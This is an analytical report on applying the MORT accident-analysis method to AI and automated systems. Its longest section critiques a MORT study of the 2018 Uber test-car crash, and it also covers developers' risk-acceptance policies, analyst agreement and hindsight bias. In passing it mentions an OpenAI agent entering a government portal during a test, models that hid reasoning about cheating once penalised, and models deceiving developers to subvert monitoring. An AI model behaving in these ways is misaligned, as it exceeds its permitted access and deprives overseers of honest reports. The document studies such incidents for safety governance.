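The GPT-4o update does not meet the first condition. OpenAI says no tester explicitly named sycophancy. If that is true, whoever approved the launch could not have accepted that risk, so it remains under oversights and omissions. Proof that the Slack discussion had reached the decision-makers would satisfy the first condition but not the others.

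### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

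The old pledge barred managers from accepting the risk of continuing without adequate safeguards, whatever the commercial cost. Under version 3.0, whether they can accept it depends partly on how far ahead Anthropic is. Someone has to judge that lead without being able to examine competitors' unreleased models. An analyst would therefore check the policy to see which role decides whether a lead is significant, and the company's records for the evidence used.

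The change was meant to avoid slowing development, according to Semafor's headline. The argument for this kind of exception is that if a careful company stops while an equally capable rival continues, the dangerous model will arrive anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the careful company will have less influence over how the industry handles it.

In terms of the R branch, this argument classes the danger with hurricanes, as a serious risk that the company can't eliminate. That category fits the danger from rivals' models, which Anthropic can't prevent. But Anthropic could choose not to build its own model, so the danger from that model fits better among the risks that cost too much to correct. For those risks, the manual requires someone to weigh the cost against the consequences. Anthropic would do the weighing and bear much of the cost of a pause, but the consequences could fall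 on anyone.

The new version has one advantage under MA1, where Knox and Eicher ask whether staff can carry out a policy without conflict. A policy that states when the company will continue is more useful to regulators and customers than a pledge that gives false assurance because executives would abandon it under pressure. Anthropic paused some work later in 2026, but those pauses covered narrower activities than the old pledge did, and outsiders can't be sure the company will pause again.

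OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement gives an analyst a dated record, but the other conditions depend largely on the company's own judgement.

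### Risks to people who never agreed

Suppose a developer meets every condition in the R branch. Its chief executive signs a detailed acceptance of the risk that criminals will use a new model against hospitals. No hospital has seen the document. The objection to calling this an assumed risk runs as follows:

1. The R branch tests only what happened inside the company.
2. A company can meet all the conditions for a risk whose harm would fall mainly on outsiders.
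3. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people unless they agree, or someone entitled to act for them does.
4. The chief executive's authority comes from the company, which the outsiders never authorised to act for them.
5. A risk can therefore be properly "assumed" in MORT's sense although nobody had the right to accept it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Services Australia, for example, knew nothing of the test in which OpenAI's agent entered its portal, and a signed acceptance of the risk at OpenAI would not have changed that. MORT began in the government's nuclear programme, where the difference between insiders and outsiders was smaller. Managers' authority there came ultimately from elected officials, whereas at an AI developer it comes from the owners and directors. Many of the people at risk from the nuclear programme were also employees who knew something of the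 dangers.

One reply is that the R branch only classifies causes. An investigator who writes "assumed risk" reports that a manager knew of the danger and decided to go ahead, which may be worse than an oversight. This is a fair reading of the manual, but executives have an interest in treating the label as a defence ("We followed our framework and accepted the residual risk"), so an analyst should also state who would have suffered the harm.

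The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Drivers, airlines and power stations put strangers at some risk, and none could operate if each stranger had a veto. Societies handle this mostly through law, and elected bodies decide how much risk people may impose on others. A weaker premise would require the agreement of a legitimate public authority, and the objection would then apply only where the law leaves the decision to the company.

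The law has begun to affect how AI developers decide whether to accept a risk. OpenAI cites California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice as the reasons for its governance framework. Under that framework, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI will update its report on a model sold in the EU if the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. These duties make acceptance easier to inspect. But the framework uses terms such as "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI itself defines the tiers against which it measures its models. A public authority has required OpenAI to justify its decision to accept a risk, but the company still makes that decision.

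An independent auditor could check whether the tests were sound, the estimate was realistic and the risk was signed off before launch. OpenAI's framework calls for outside evaluation when the company considers it warranted and it is available, and lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether to seek independent opinions. Even a compulsory audit would not mean that outsiders had agreed to the risk, unless the auditor answered to a public body and could stop the release.

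A developer can also argue that outsiders benefit. OpenAI says models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it limited the most advanced capabilities at first. This could reduce the total harm, but organisations with the staff to use the models benefit first. A small hospital without a security team may face the same attackers with no extra help. Public warning gives such organisations some time to prepare. OpenAI mentioned a possible Critical level 27 days before the release and confirmed it two days before the release.

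MORT doesn't settle how much risk a company may impose on strangers or who should speak for them. Knox and Eicher come closest in the M branch, where they ask whether the whole programme will be "as advertised" to the public. An analyst can use this question to hold a developer to its published promises, such as a rule to halt, but a company can satisfy it by promising less. Because the manual allows extra branches, an analyst could add a box under R for whether the people who would bear the harm, or a public body acting for them, had any say in the decision. The analyst would have to take the criterion for colouring that box from law or ethics, and should state the criterion beside the verdict.

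## What a MORT analysis of the 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash found

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car driven by a computer hit and killed her. Like the hospitals in the earlier example, Herzberg had never agreed to the risk. The crash is the subject of the only known published MORT analysis of a system built on machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing every rule by hand.

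The analyst, Sanjeev Appicharla, relied mainly on a public report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Anyone can therefore check the analysis against its main source.

### The crash

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next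 lane, although she was walking across the road.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The system first suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The delay also gave the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the system still could not use maximum braking, because Uber's design allowed that only to avoid a crash, not to make one less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

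Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had put a second employee in the passenger seat until autumn 2017, about five months before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's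 crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

A MORT analyst would order these causes differently, starting with Uber's management rather than the operator's unsafe act, because the board found Uber's risk assessment and oversight inadequate. The analyst would ask why management had left one person unsupervised to watch the road.

### A combined method

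*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) is a single-author desk study that combines MORT with three other approaches. Appicharla posted a preprint in July 2024, and the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body, issued the paper in July 2026.

The first addition is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when gaps in successive defences line up. Reason distinguished active failures by people at the front line from latent failures, which are earlier management decisions whose effects stay hidden until something triggers them. The second is Jens Rasmussen's 1997 risk management framework, which groups everyone who controls a hazard into levels, from workers up to government, and describes how economic pressure can push companies towards unsafe practice.

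The third is research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts that lead people into predictable errors. For example, people tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example of it. Appicharla got permission from the owner of the MORT documents to add human factors to the tree, and took the extra questions partly from Reason's work on commitment, competence and awareness of hazards.

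The study also contains three short equations without numbers, such as one in which a hazardous event plus less than adequate braking equals an accident. Each functions as an AND gate, though Appicharla suggests that with suitable data they could be used to calculate risk.

Appicharla had earlier applied the same risk model to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, whose flight-control software did not use machine learning. Other MORT analyses of AI systems may exist, including some done with the help of language models. Establishing that the Tempe study is the first or only one would require a systematic search of the safety literature, and even that would miss analyses that companies keep private.

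### The findings, branch by branch

Appicharla used the codes of the 2009 manual. The table below translates them into the 1992 codes.

| Box in the study (2009) | 1992 code | Appicharla's finding |
|---|---|---|
| SB1, harmful energy flow | SB1 | LTA: the operator did not watch the road |
| SB2, vulnerable people or objects | SB3 | LTA: the pedestrian crossed where state law forbade it |
| SB3, barriers and controls | SB2 | LTA: eight barriers, from federal policy to road users' behaviour |
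| SA2, stabilisation and restoration | SA2 | Adequate |
| SC1, control of work and process | SC1 | LTA: Uber had no safety management system |
| SD1, technical information | SD1 | LTA: gaps in expertise and in knowledge of the learning algorithms |
| MA3, risk management system | MA3 | LTA: federal policy relied on developers' voluntary self-assessments |
| MB1, risk management policy | MB1 | LTA: states had no common standard for tests |
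| MB3, risk analysis process | MB3 | LTA: gaps in requirements, automatic controls and the review of human factors |

The SA2 finding agrees with the board's. Police arrived four minutes after the emergency call, and fire and medical crews arrived eight minutes after it. The box for preventing a second accident can also be green, because Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day in all its locations.

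The list of barriers is less useful than it could be, because Appicharla marks each one as less than adequate without saying whether it failed, was not used or was not provided. The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged with Volvo for them to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, so in MORT terms they were "not used". Appicharla writes that Uber's test plan "did not include" such backup systems, which suggests that they were not provided.

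After this verdict, the analyst asks why Uber switched the systems off. According to the NTSB, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources. Uber solved both problems after the crash, so the barrier had been practicable. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but separate track tests in Britain also found that a standard Volvo could avoid the dummy pedestrian or slow down significantly before hitting it.

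Another of Appicharla's findings under MA3, a concern about test vehicles operating outside the conditions their developers designed them for, does not fit this crash. The car in Tempe was on a route Uber had mapped, within Uber's 45 mph limit for tests, in dry weather, and Uber had not restricted testing at night. Since the car was within its permitted conditions, the relevant question is whether Uber had set them properly.

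The study also states that nobody prepared two engineering documents, a concept of operations and an operational concept, which describe how an organisation and its users will work with a system. The board found that Uber's test group had no formal safety plan, but the board's report mentions neither document. An analyst should therefore colour that item blue.

### The learning algorithms

Appicharla's most important criticism is that the board did not investigate why the learning algorithms misclassified Herzberg, or whether a gap in their training data was the cause. Appicharla adds that the board did not ask Uber for this information, and concedes that the criticism relies on hindsight.

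The board's report largely supports the first part. It mentions machine learning only in passing, as a technology whose development will involve errors, and does not discuss training data. The board also explains the misclassification inconsistently. It writes in one passage that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere describes how the system could predict the path of someone it had classified as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, the board says only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

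But the board did examine the software around the classifier in detail. It traced each change of classification and identified two design decisions that made the changes dangerous. The system discarded an object's history after each change, and it was not designed to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross between crosswalks. People had made both decisions, and investigators could find them without examining the training data.

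The claim that the board never requested the data is harder to check. According to the board's report, Uber supplied a comprehensive set of recordings from the trip, but the report does not list everything the investigators asked for. The board's files also include the *Vehicle Automation Report*, a separate 16-page NTSB document on the driving system. The board's correspondence with Uber would be the best evidence of what it requested.

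The missing explanation matters because the system could do little once it recognised the emergency. Uber had limited both how hard it could brake and how quickly it could increase its braking. A rough calculation from the board's figures suggests that if the system had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The better chance to save her came in the preceding four seconds, when the system was misclassifying her.

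Uber later ran a simulation in which its software of September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the software used tracking history and predicted pedestrians' paths, and had removed the one-second delay. The board doesn't explain why the software classified the pedestrian correctly. An investigator would want Uber to repeat the simulation with one change at a time, and to disclose whether it had retrained the classifier on more images of people with bicycles.

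### Biases at every level

Appicharla concludes that biases at every level, from the operator to the regulators, contributed to the crash. This conclusion is well supported for the operator. The board cites experiments and accident studies in which people monitored automation poorly, and reports that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Appicharla attributes this complacency to a mental shortcut based on similarity, which is one possible explanation of an effect researchers had already measured.

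The study offers no comparable evidence about the higher levels. Appicharla infers from the lack of common state standards that policymakers had an "omission bias", meaning they left something out because it did not come to mind. But Arizona's governor had issued executive orders on automated vehicles in 2015 and again on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. The state had evidently thought about testing and decided, perhaps unwisely, to impose few requirements, possibly to attract developers.

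Appicharla makes a similar inference about the outside experts who reviewed Uber's safety after the crash, treating their supposed neglect of the learning algorithms as evidence of bias. According to the NTSB, the reviews led to recommendations on technical performance as well as on operations and organisation. Someone would have to read the reviews to know whether they covered the classifier, and if they didn't, the terms of the contract could be the reason.

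Attributing a failure to bias is a claim about how someone reasoned, so an investigator needs evidence such as minutes, interviews or a series of estimates that err in the same direction. If every missing rule or test counts as proof of a bias, no finding could count against the theory. MORT puts a risk that a regulator forgot on a different branch of the tree from one that the regulator weighed and accepted. An investigator who sees a missing rule and calls it "omission bias" on that basis alone has chosen between those branches without evidence.

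### What MORT contributed

MORT supplied the list of boxes, the comparison with an adequate system, and the questions about knowledge under SD1. One of those boxes covers the question of local knowledge, and Appicharla entered the learning algorithms there. This is the study's most useful finding, because the board's report does not address that question.

The Swiss cheese model mainly added vocabulary. For instance, Appicharla calls Herzberg's crossing an active failure, but the board had already listed it as a contributing factor. Rasmussen's framework had a greater effect because it brought in the regulators. Appicharla assigns its first four levels to the controls table and the top two to the management table. As a result, the rows for MA3 and MB1 are about federal and state authorities, although in MORT these boxes concern the management of the organisation under investigation. Uber's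 management appears in the management table only under MB3.

Rasmussen's framework also underlies AcciMap, a chart that arranges causes by level of society and links them with arrows. According to Appicharla, Read and colleagues (2022) used AcciMap to study accidents involving automated vehicles. They also noted that analyses meant to predict accidents had not yet covered risks across the whole system, from government to road user. Appicharla says that the MORT results can be compared with theirs but does not compare the two lists of causes.

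An AcciMap of the Tempe crash would show Arizona's lack of an approval process near the top, Uber's missing safety plan below it, and the operator's phone near the bottom. This layout suits a crash with causes in several organisations better than MORT, whose M branch describes only one organisation. A MORT analyst could draw a separate tree for each organisation, with Arizona's oversight as a barrier on Uber's tree. However, an AcciMap starts empty, so it would not prompt the analyst to ask about a cause that the investigators had overlooked.

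Appicharla ends the study by claiming that the board's recommendations do not address the wider social and technical system. This conflicts with the board's report, which addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona and one to the association of state vehicle administrators. Appicharla also writes earlier in the study that the recommendations implicitly used Rasmussen's framework. It would be correct to make the narrower criticism that none of the six recommendations deals specifically with training data or classifier testing.

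### The missing boxes

Appicharla's tables have no rows for assumed risks, for policy (MA1) or its implementation (MA2), or for any of the boxes from SD2 to SD6. A lack of evidence can't be the reason, because the board's report allows an analyst to fill in several of them:

| Box | Evidence from the NTSB | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| MA1, policy | The test group had a list of core values but no formal safety plan | Red |
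| MA2, responsibility | The head of operations was also safety manager, without experience in safety management | Red |
| MA2, directives | The phone ban was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it individually | Red |
| SD2, readiness | The report describes no readiness review before tests with one operator | Blue |
| SD3, maintenance | Staff recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash; investigators found no mechanical defects | Green |
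| SD5, supervision | Managers rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators | Red |

The row on supervision helps to explain the operator's behaviour. Uber's policy was to dismiss operators for using a phone while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken this rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Managers usually checked video only after someone had reported a possible violation, so they probably missed others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times since her training and had received an award for her performance. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving.

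### Was removing the second operator an assumed risk?

Uber chose to put one person in each car instead of two. That was a deliberate decision, but it still has to meet the conditions for an assumed risk. The board's evidence on each one is as follows:

| Condition | Evidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, named event | Uber's stated reasons do not mention a distracted lone operator | Blue |
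| Analysed | The board found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency | Red |
| Calculated where possible | The report gives no estimate by Uber of how often operators looked away | Blue |
| Evaluated | The report mentions no limit with which Uber compared the risk | Blue |
| Accepted with delegated authority | Uber called the change an "operational decision"; the report does not name who made it | Blue |

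One red condition is enough to keep the decision under oversights and omissions. Uber told the NTSB that it made the change because it could put more test cars on the road, and because a new tablet had made recording unusual events simple enough for one person to do while also watching the road. Neither reason shows that Uber had considered what would happen if the remaining operator stopped paying attention.

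Uber's precautions show that it knew of the general danger of inattention, but not that it had accepted the specific risk of operating without a second person in the car. It banned phones, installed cameras facing the operators, and told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which it said would promote vigilance. It also trained them to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. To accept the specific risk, someone had to ask how much the danger would grow without the second person. Managers could have estimated this by sampling the video they already had. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the vehicles would be for their drivers.

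The second employee's job description may explain the oversight. The employee was an "event tagger", who followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Officially, the job was to collect data, so the tablet seemed to make the role unnecessary. The board pointed out that a person in the passenger seat could also spot a hazard and remind the driver of her duties. Uber had therefore removed a barrier that it had probably never listed as one. An ETBA table for the two-person arrangement could have exposed this if the analyst had listed everything in the car that could stop a collision, not only what Uber classed as safety equipment.

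The tagger might not have saved Herzberg, since someone looking at a laptop can also miss a pedestrian. A colleague in the next seat would more likely have noticed a television show playing on the driver's phone. Other developers had kept the second person in the car, including Cruise, the self-driving company affiliated with General Motors (Fortune, 2019). Uber could have examined their practice before it made the change.

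The one-second braking delay is closer to being an assumed risk. Uber had identified a specific danger, that false alarms could trigger violent manoeuvres, and had chosen to rely on the human operator in emergencies instead, so it had compared two risks, at least informally. An analyst would still need the test data behind that choice and the name of the person who approved it.

Even if Uber had properly accepted the braking delay, it would have needed to review that decision in autumn 2017, when it removed the second employee. The delay was tolerable only if an attentive human was ready to brake, which was less certain with one operator. The change therefore called for a new hazard analysis, but the board doesn't report that Uber carried one out. A dated analysis of the switch to one operator, signed by someone entitled to accept the risk, would be grounds to reconsider how both decisions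 are classified.

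## Checking how far the findings can be trusted

Appicharla worked alone when analysing the Tempe crash, so nobody knows whether a second analyst with the same NTSB report would have marked the same boxes red, meaning less than adequate. Before relying on the red boxes in any MORT analysis, a reader should ask whether another analyst would have marked the same ones, whether the analyst judged decisions by their outcome and would have marked different boxes after a harmless launch, and how much of the evidence the developer chose to release.

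### Agreement between analysts

The simplest check is for two analysts to colour the same boxes separately and compare the results before discussing them. In an invented example, they colour 40 boxes and compare only whether each box is red:

| | Second analyst: red | Second analyst: not red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: red | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| First analyst: not red | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

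The two analysts agree on 28 boxes, or 70 per cent, but some of this agreement could be due to chance. Each coloured 55 per cent of the boxes red. Two people who used red at that rate without looking at the evidence would both choose it for 30.25 per cent of the boxes (0.55 × 0.55) and both choose another colour for 20.25 per cent (0.45 × 0.45), so they would agree on 50.5 per cent.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

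kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

These analysts' agreement was about two-fifths of the way from chance (a kappa of 0) to perfect (a kappa of 1). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.68 by a standard approximation. Even that interval assumes that the boxes are independent, which several of the GPT-4o boxes, for example, were not.

Counting boxes that nobody would dispute makes agreement look better. Suppose both analysts also crossed out the same 60 irrelevant boxes, such as the one for rescuing trapped victims. If they count these as "not red", they agree on 88 of 100 boxes and kappa rises to 0.65, although they still disagree on the same 12. They should leave out any box that both crossed out. They should also keep green and blue separate when comparing ratings. Otherwise, an analyst who found a safeguard adequate (green) would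 appear to agree with one who found no evidence about it (blue).

The analysts should then find out why they disagreed about the 12 boxes. They may have read different documents, applied different criteria or understood a question in the manual differently. If they still disagree after sharing their evidence and writing down a common criterion, the report should give both colours with the reasons for each.

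High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct. Two analysts who rely on the same company statement will both repeat its errors.

### Trials and reviews of MORT

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an exercise that comes close to a practical trial of MORT. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes how volunteers from government, universities and industry applied different methods to past accidents, mostly using published investigation reports. Eleven teams started and six finished, and the teams used eighteen methods in all. One team applied MORT to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured at least 180.

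The team reported that MORT took weeks, whereas ETBA took days. It thought that MORT needed to be used with other methods, and that people could learn it without extensive training only "to some extent". It rated MORT as covering everything from the work itself up to the company, but not regulators or government.

Dien's *Event Analysis Methods Evaluation Criteria* defines replication as different analysts reaching more or less the same result when they apply the same method to the same event. The team left the entry for replication blank, and Dien's summary of the exercise shows a row of question marks for it.

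The exercise could not have measured replication for any method, because no two of the teams that finished studied the same accident. Two teams answered "yes" to replication for AcciMap, but they were giving opinions about the method, since one had studied the Buncefield fuel depot fire and the other the 2015 disaster in Tianjin.

The rating of MORT was not fully independent either. According to *BP Texas City Accident*, by Dien, Dechy and colleagues, the rating team included J. Kingston of the NRI Foundation, which maintains the MORT manual.

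*Comparison of some selected methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2004) compared fourteen methods by their characteristics, without testing them. Sklet classed MORT as a secondary method, one that supplements others, and noted that it does not show the sequence of events. He also put it among the methods that require formal education and training. Such ratings are judgements, and reviewers can disagree on them. Sklet put AcciMap in the same training category, but both teams that rated AcciMap in the European exercise found it easy to learn.

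Sweden's nuclear industry had used one accident investigation method since the 1990s, and the country's nuclear regulator wanted to know how well that method found root causes compared with others. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the field for the regulator. Strömgren, Bergqvist and colleagues (2015) describe a general impression that investigators choose a method without reflection or argument. A MORT report should therefore explain why its analyst chose MORT.

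Neither Allford and Wood nor Sklet gives a figure for agreement between MORT analysts, so a team has to measure it for each case. Repeating a whole analysis could take several more weeks. It would be quicker for a second analyst to recolour a sample of boxes that includes all those behind the main recommendations.

### Hindsight

An analyst who knows that a launch caused harm can easily overestimate how clear the warnings were beforehand. The NRI Foundation addressed this problem in 3CA, a shorter method for analysing the causes of incidents. *3CA Control Change Cause Analysis Form C* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2010) advises against findings that someone "did not" or "failed to" do something. Such findings discourage investigators from asking why people acted as they did, and give too much weight to individual responsibility and too little to context.

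MORT is vulnerable to this problem because an LTA verdict usually means that something did not happen. One remedy is to expand each red box into the four statements that Kingston and colleagues ask for:

- what people actually did
- what the analyst expected them to do
- which standard justifies that expectation
- why the action made sense to them at the time

The red boxes for the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic rest on Anthropic's own list of checks that would have helped. Anthropic wrote that list after the incidents, so it is a hindsight standard. To keep the boxes red, the analyst should find a standard that predates the incidents, such as a clause in the contract or an established security rule that isolation be tested before an attack exercise. Checking the fourth statement would require interviewing the staff who told the models that they were offline.

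A second analyst can also repeat the analysis using only the records that existed the day before the launch. If the box for readiness criteria is red in the original analysis but green in this one, knowledge of the outcome may have influenced the first verdict. This check works better with obscure launches, because it is difficult to conceal the outcome of a famous one. Kingston and colleagues also suggest having a "critical friend" challenge the analysis.

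### Comparing harmful and harmless launches

Even when a box is judged fairly, the result may explain little. Suppose the box for outstanding items is red in 90 per cent of harmful launches. Analysts also need to know how often it is red in harmless ones. If that figure is 80 per cent, the ratio of the two rates is 1.125, and the box barely distinguishes harmful launches from harmless ones.

If 5 per cent of all launches cause harm, learning that this box is red raises the probability of harm to only about 5.6 per cent. If the box were red in 15 per cent of harmless launches, it would be red six times as often in harmful launches as in harmless ones, and the probability would rise to 24 per cent.

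A low ratio shows that the red box can't by itself explain why this launch caused harm when so many others with the same weakness did not. The red box may still be important. Most houses with a broken lock are not burgled on any given night, but the lock may be how a burglar got into the one that was. Likewise, leaving concerns about models unresolved may do no harm until one of them happens to be about a dangerous fault.

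To calculate such ratios, a developer needs the same records for every launch: the readiness criteria, the test results for the released version, the testers' concerns and how staff resolved them, the names of the approvers, and any changes made after the review. Staff should save these records at the time, because nobody has a reason to reconstruct them after a successful launch. The person who colours the boxes on the MORT chart should not know which launches caused harm.

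The developer also has to define "harmless" in advance, for example as no serious incident within six months. Automated monitoring isn't enough to establish this, so the records should also include complaints from users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

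Cancelled launches need their own entries. If managers usually cancel a launch when a certain box is red, the few that go ahead may be the mildest cases. An analyst who saw only completed launches could wrongly conclude that the box doesn't matter.

Small samples also make the comparison less reliable. With 20 launches of each kind, the first example would give 18 red boxes against 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing reliably between rates of 90 and 80 per cent would take about 200 launches of each kind. No single developer is likely to have 200 harmful launches, so the comparison could detect only large differences.

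Near misses, which MORT calls incidents, would provide more cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Until developers pool records of them, an analyst can usually say that a weakness was present and plausibly contributed, but not how much it raised the risk.

### What an outsider can see

An outsider should report how many boxes are blue, and in which branches. If an analysis of 40 boxes has 10 red, 10 green and 20 blue, then half of the boxes with enough evidence are red, but with full evidence the red share of all 40 could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. The developer influences which boxes stay blue, because it decides what to publish.

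Sidhu and colleagues list organisational records that could show whether governance choices contributed to an incident. These records include documented safeguards, approval and escalation pathways, and "risk-assumption registers", which are the records the R branch requires.

The table below matches sources of evidence to the boxes they can help to colour. The matching is an adaptation.

| Source | Boxes it can help to colour | Boxes likely to stay blue |
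|---|---|---|
| Developer's public account | SB1 to SB4, SA2, parts of SD1 and SD2 | Most of MA2 and R |
| Incident report required by law | SB1, SB3, SA2 | MA2, MA3 and R |
| An agent's activity logs | SB1, SB2, SB4, parts of SD5 | SD2, MA1 to MA3 and R |
| Outside investigator with access to staff and records | Potentially all | Those outside the agreed scope |

The first thing to check about an outside investigation is its terms, such as whether METR can publish everything it finds at Anthropic. The NTSB's report on Uber shows how much an investigator with public authority can establish.

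Reporting laws cover fewer events than MORT does. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, such as death or serious damage to property, and does not include near misses. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases.

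California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of the term. One type of incident in the definition need not have caused harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

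The access to the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the public record shows no injury or catastrophic risk. The clause on deception would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and an investigator would need the logs to establish whether it had. A developer could therefore comply fully with such a law, and outsiders could still have no official report on an event like this one.

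A required report may not contain enough information to judge the management boxes either. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main reporting frameworks cover the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive root causes. None of these headings directly covers who accepted the risk. The reports also go to public authorities, which may not publish them.

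Logs can fill some of the gaps in the evidence about incidents involving AI agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request.

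An investigator shouldn't rely on an agent's written reasoning alone. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. The investigator should therefore compare the reasoning with the commands the agent ran and the network traffic it produced.

### The objections from systems safety

Some critics reject the search for deficient parts altogether. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because safety depends on how the components interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI.

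One example is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still treat patients unfairly. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, so an analyst who asked only whether anyone had considered that risk might have coloured the box green.

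A part's good record in one system is not enough to show that it is safe in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX 8 had already performed successfully on a military aircraft, but the MAX 8 version had important differences, which pilots were not told about.

This criticism applies less to MORT than to a simple chain of events, because MORT has boxes for coordination, conflicting goals and the analysis of planned changes, and its M branch has no time order. But the analyst still judges one box at a time. An analyst who separately checked how each change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was reviewed could have coloured every review green and missed the combined effect of the changes.

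Rasmussen objected to explaining accidents as departures from rules. People at work constantly adapt to pressures of cost and workload, so written rules rarely describe exactly what they do. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, even if people break it every day without harm. The example of a box that is red in 80 per cent of harmless launches illustrates the same objection. If most successful launches go ahead with unresolved concerns, the investigator needs to ask what pressures made that normal.

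Leveson's alternative for accidents is Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). It is closely related to System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use before anything has gone wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps in STPA. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent, and second diagrams the people and machines that control the process, with the instructions they send and the feedback they receive. Third, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, such as an instruction that is missing, wrong or badly timed. Fourth, the analyst works out scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur and lead to a loss.

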